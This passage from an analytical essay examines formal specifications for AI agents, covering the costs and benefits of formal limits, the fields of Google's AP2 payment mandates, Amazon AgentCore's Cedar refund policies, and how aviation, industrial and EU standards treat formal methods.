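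A single formal limit can be worthwhile even for a one-off decision. Suppose "never offer more than $30 million" costs $200 to write and check, reduces harmful misreadings by half a percentage point, and wrongly blocks the deal 1% of the time. If the company avoids $10,000 of expected harm and loses $1,000 to blocked actions, it gains $8,800 after the $200 cost. O'Reilly's article similarly recommends specifying boundaries rather than outcomes for exploratory work. It recommends much more specification for predictable work, like transforming data, and for teams of agents, because an agent that receives another's output treats any misreading in it as fact.

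The model leaves out some things that favour formality. It uses average losses, but a company that couldn't survive a $2 million mistake should pay more than the average loss to avoid one. It also assumes that the company bears the harm. If customers bear most of it, the company may skip a specification that would be worthwhile overall. This seems the best reason for a regulator to require specifications.

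However, a formula's mistakes tend to come all at once. A p₁ of 0.1% could mean that one refund in a thousand goes wrong every year, or that there is a 1% chance that the formula gets a tenth of all refunds wrong, which would affect 5,000 customers in a bad year.

Companies can measure some of these quantities for repeated work, but they have to guess all of the probabilities for a novel decision. With repeated work, they can run a monitor without letting it block anything and count how many correct actions it would have stopped.

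### Payment mandates

Online purchases suit formal rules because there are so many of them and they all have a price, a seller and a product. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines a common set of fields for these purchases, so programmers can write the checking code once and each shopper only has to supply the values.

A shopper gives authorisation through signed records called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, explains that the checkout mandate covers what the shopper wants to buy and the payment mandate covers how they want to pay. He calls both durable records of consent. If the shopper is present, they sign the final cart. If they will be away, they sign "open" mandates with limits, and the agent later adds "closed" mandates for a particular cart that it assesses as within those limits.

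AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of gold trainers in a women's size 9 for at most $200. The main fields in the user's open mandates are:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `line_items` | One pair, identified by a product code | The cart must contain exactly these items |
| `allowed_merchants` | Demo Merchant | Who may sell them |
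| `amount_range` | 0 to 20000 cents | The price |
| `allowed_payees` | Demo Merchant | Who may receive the money |
| `reference` | A digital fingerprint of the checkout mandate | Which purchase the payment is for |
| `cnf` | The agent's public key | Which agent may use the mandate |
| `iat` and `exp` | Two times an hour apart | When the permission starts and ends |
| `vct` | A type and version number | Which set of fields applies |

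Other fields can limit which card the agent uses, when the payment occurs, which companies may initiate it, how often the agent may buy something, and how much the agent may spend in total.

When the agent finds the trainers for $199, the merchant signs a cart. The agent's closed checkout mandate contains that cart and its fingerprint. The closed payment mandate lists the payee, the amount and the card, and repeats the fingerprint so that nobody can attach the payment to another cart. The merchant then checks the cart against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do these checks, even if a participant uses a language model for everything else. The checks would reject a cart with an extra pair of socks or a price of $201.

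The user's request stays in prose. The shopping agent decides what the user wants and drafts the mandates, and AP2's specification does not cover how it does this. The user then has to confirm the draft on a screen that no language model controls. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, "close to the main stage" and for no more than $1,000. The price limit fits in `amount_range`, but there is no field for being close to the stage. The agent would have to turn that preference into a list of acceptable tickets, and the user would have to notice if the list included seats behind a pillar.

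In an earlier version of AP2, the signed "intent mandate" had a field for a natural-language description of the purchase, alongside fields that a program could check. A yes-or-no field could let the agent buy without further approval once the conditions were met, according to the docs.rs documentation for the code library *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*. Signing a description preserves evidence of what the user agreed to, but it doesn't let a merchant's program determine whether a seat is close to the stage.

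The new version still contains some prose. Each acceptable product has a title for people to read and a code, and the matching rule checks only the code. If an agent put the title "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" next to the code for a different shoe, the user could approve one product and the merchant, following the rule, could accept the other. The screen that shows the mandate could prevent this by looking up the code. The merchant's cart also describes shipping and returns in prose ("30-day returns" in the sample), and none of the standard constraints covers either.

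Even the formal fields can confuse people. The definition of `amount_range` uses cents, so 20000 means $200, but the example beside it gives a maximum of 100.50. The definition of `budget` gives no unit, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A developer who entered a budget in cents by mistake would authorise 100 times the intended amount.

AP2 also keeps the harm from wrongly blocked purchases fairly small. A merchant whose program doesn't recognise a constraint must take the safe choice and treat it as failed, but can then ask the user to approve the cart directly. This lowers B in the model for most purchases. It wouldn't help much with concert tickets that sell out in a minute while the user is asleep.

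### Adoption of payment mandates

In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agents' payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a format for evidence of what a user authorised. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* introduced version 0.2 of AP2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. A FIDO working group is still developing the specifications.

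AP2 seems to be at an early stage. Its sample programs use mock payment providers, and according to its documentation, the protocol will become critical "in the near future", when people actually delegate purchases. It also has competitors. In October, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) told merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. In September, McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported on an effort to make the schemes work together.

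EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has also proposed a shared record of what shoppers authorise. Its "Intent Services" would let companies register and look up a consumer's authorisation before, during and after a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Demand may be limited for now, since the same article reports that only 37% of consumers would let an agent authorise a payment, compared with 56% who would let it search for and compare products.

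These schemes mostly put limits on the transaction. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, points out that Verifiable Intent's constraints don't cover outside conditions, such as whether a venue is open when the agent pays. The draft proposes a new group of constraints for these conditions. More fields would let shoppers formalise more of what they want, but merchants would have to support each one, and shoppers would have more to check before signing.

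### Cedar policies for agents' tools

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, can apply formal rules to any tool an agent calls through its gateway. Companies write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon created for permissions. For each call, the gateway identifies the requester, the requested action, the resource involved and the agent's inputs. Cedar then returns "allow" or "deny".

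A shortened policy for refunds could be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The Cedar policy lets an agent working for a support team member issue a refund of up to $200. Cedar denies any call that no policy permits, and one `forbid` policy overrides any number of `permit` policies. If a company forgets to write a `permit` policy for an action, the agent can't take it, which is usually better than allowing the action by default.

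The company can state a rule in ordinary language, such as "support staff may issue refunds of up to $200", and a language model drafts the policy code using a list of the available tools and their inputs. Software then checks that the tools and inputs in the draft exist. It also uses automated reasoning to flag policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain a condition that can never be true.

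These checks catch some bad drafts, but they can't determine what the company meant. If the model writes `< 200` where the company wanted `<= 200`, the policy is still valid and sensible, but the agent can't refund exactly $200. The English sentence also doesn't specify whether $200 is the limit for one refund, one customer or one day. The model has to choose, and the policy above applies the limit to each refund.

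That policy would allow a hundred refunds of $190, or $19,000 in total, because Cedar evaluates each call separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. To enforce a daily cap, another program would have to keep a running total and supply it with every call. "No refund before approval" also depends on an earlier event that Cedar doesn't record. If the agent fills in an input called `approved`, the policy is only as reliable as the agent, so the value has to come from the system that records approvals.

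Cedar's simplicity also has advantages. It has no loops, so decisions are fast, and a solver can compare two versions of a policy and find any request that one allows and the other denies. A manager who edits a policy could use those requests to check whether each change was intended. This comparison would be much harder in a language that could express everything a company might want.

Amazon announced these policies for AgentCore in December 2025 and made them generally available in March 2026. Companies can therefore buy them, unlike the research versions of Soteria and ContrAgent, but availability is weak evidence of how many agents run under them. AgentCore can also log its decisions without enforcing them, so a company can estimate b from real traffic before it blocks anyone.

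AP2's payment fields are the same for every shop, but each company has its own tools and has to write its own Cedar policies. A refund policy would quickly save a large retailer more work than it took to write. For a tool that an agent uses twice a year, having a person approve each call may take less work than writing a policy.

### What laws and standards require

No major law in force appears to require a formal specification of an AI agent's task. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable logging and design for human oversight. The documentation must describe the system's design but can be written in ordinary language.

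European payment law requires the customer's approval of most online payments to be tied to a specific amount and payee, and changing either one invalidates the approval. AP2's glossary calls this dynamic linking. A program can check both values exactly, but the law doesn't require a record of why the customer wanted to pay, so a shopper who approves $199 for the wrong trainers has still met the requirement.

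Standards for older safety-critical software also do not always require formal specifications. Aviation software usually follows DO-178C, which requires developers to write down requirements, trace them through to the code and test the result. The requirements can be in English, and the standard requires more work for software whose failure would be more dangerous. US regulators accept DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software is safe.

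DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods and applies only if a developer wants to count them towards certification. The developer must then:

- use a notation with mathematically defined syntax and meaning
- justify that the method never reports a property as true when it might be false
- describe and justify every assumption
- check that the formal version of each requirement matches the original

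Formal analysis can then replace some of the tests, but developers still have to test on the hardware that will fly. The last item on the list matters most for AI agents because it makes the developer responsible for the translation as well as the proof. A regulator could copy that item without requiring anyone to use formal methods. A company that chose to rely on a formal refund policy would then have to show that somebody had compared it with the written one.

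Other standards push harder for formal methods as the danger increases. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends formal methods for software requirements at its two middle levels and highly recommends them at the top level. A developer who doesn't follow a high recommendation has to explain why. The Common Criteria, used to evaluate the security of computer products, require a formal specification of a product's security functions at their highest level, EAL7. But developers usually choose which level to aim for, and few have a reason to choose EAL7 unless a customer insists.

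In 1991, the UK Ministry of Defence published interim standard 00-55, which required suppliers to specify safety-critical software formally. By 2004, the ministry had switched to letting suppliers choose how to show that their systems were safe. People had to write most specifications and proofs by hand in 1991, so this change is weak evidence about a requirement that language models could help suppliers meet.
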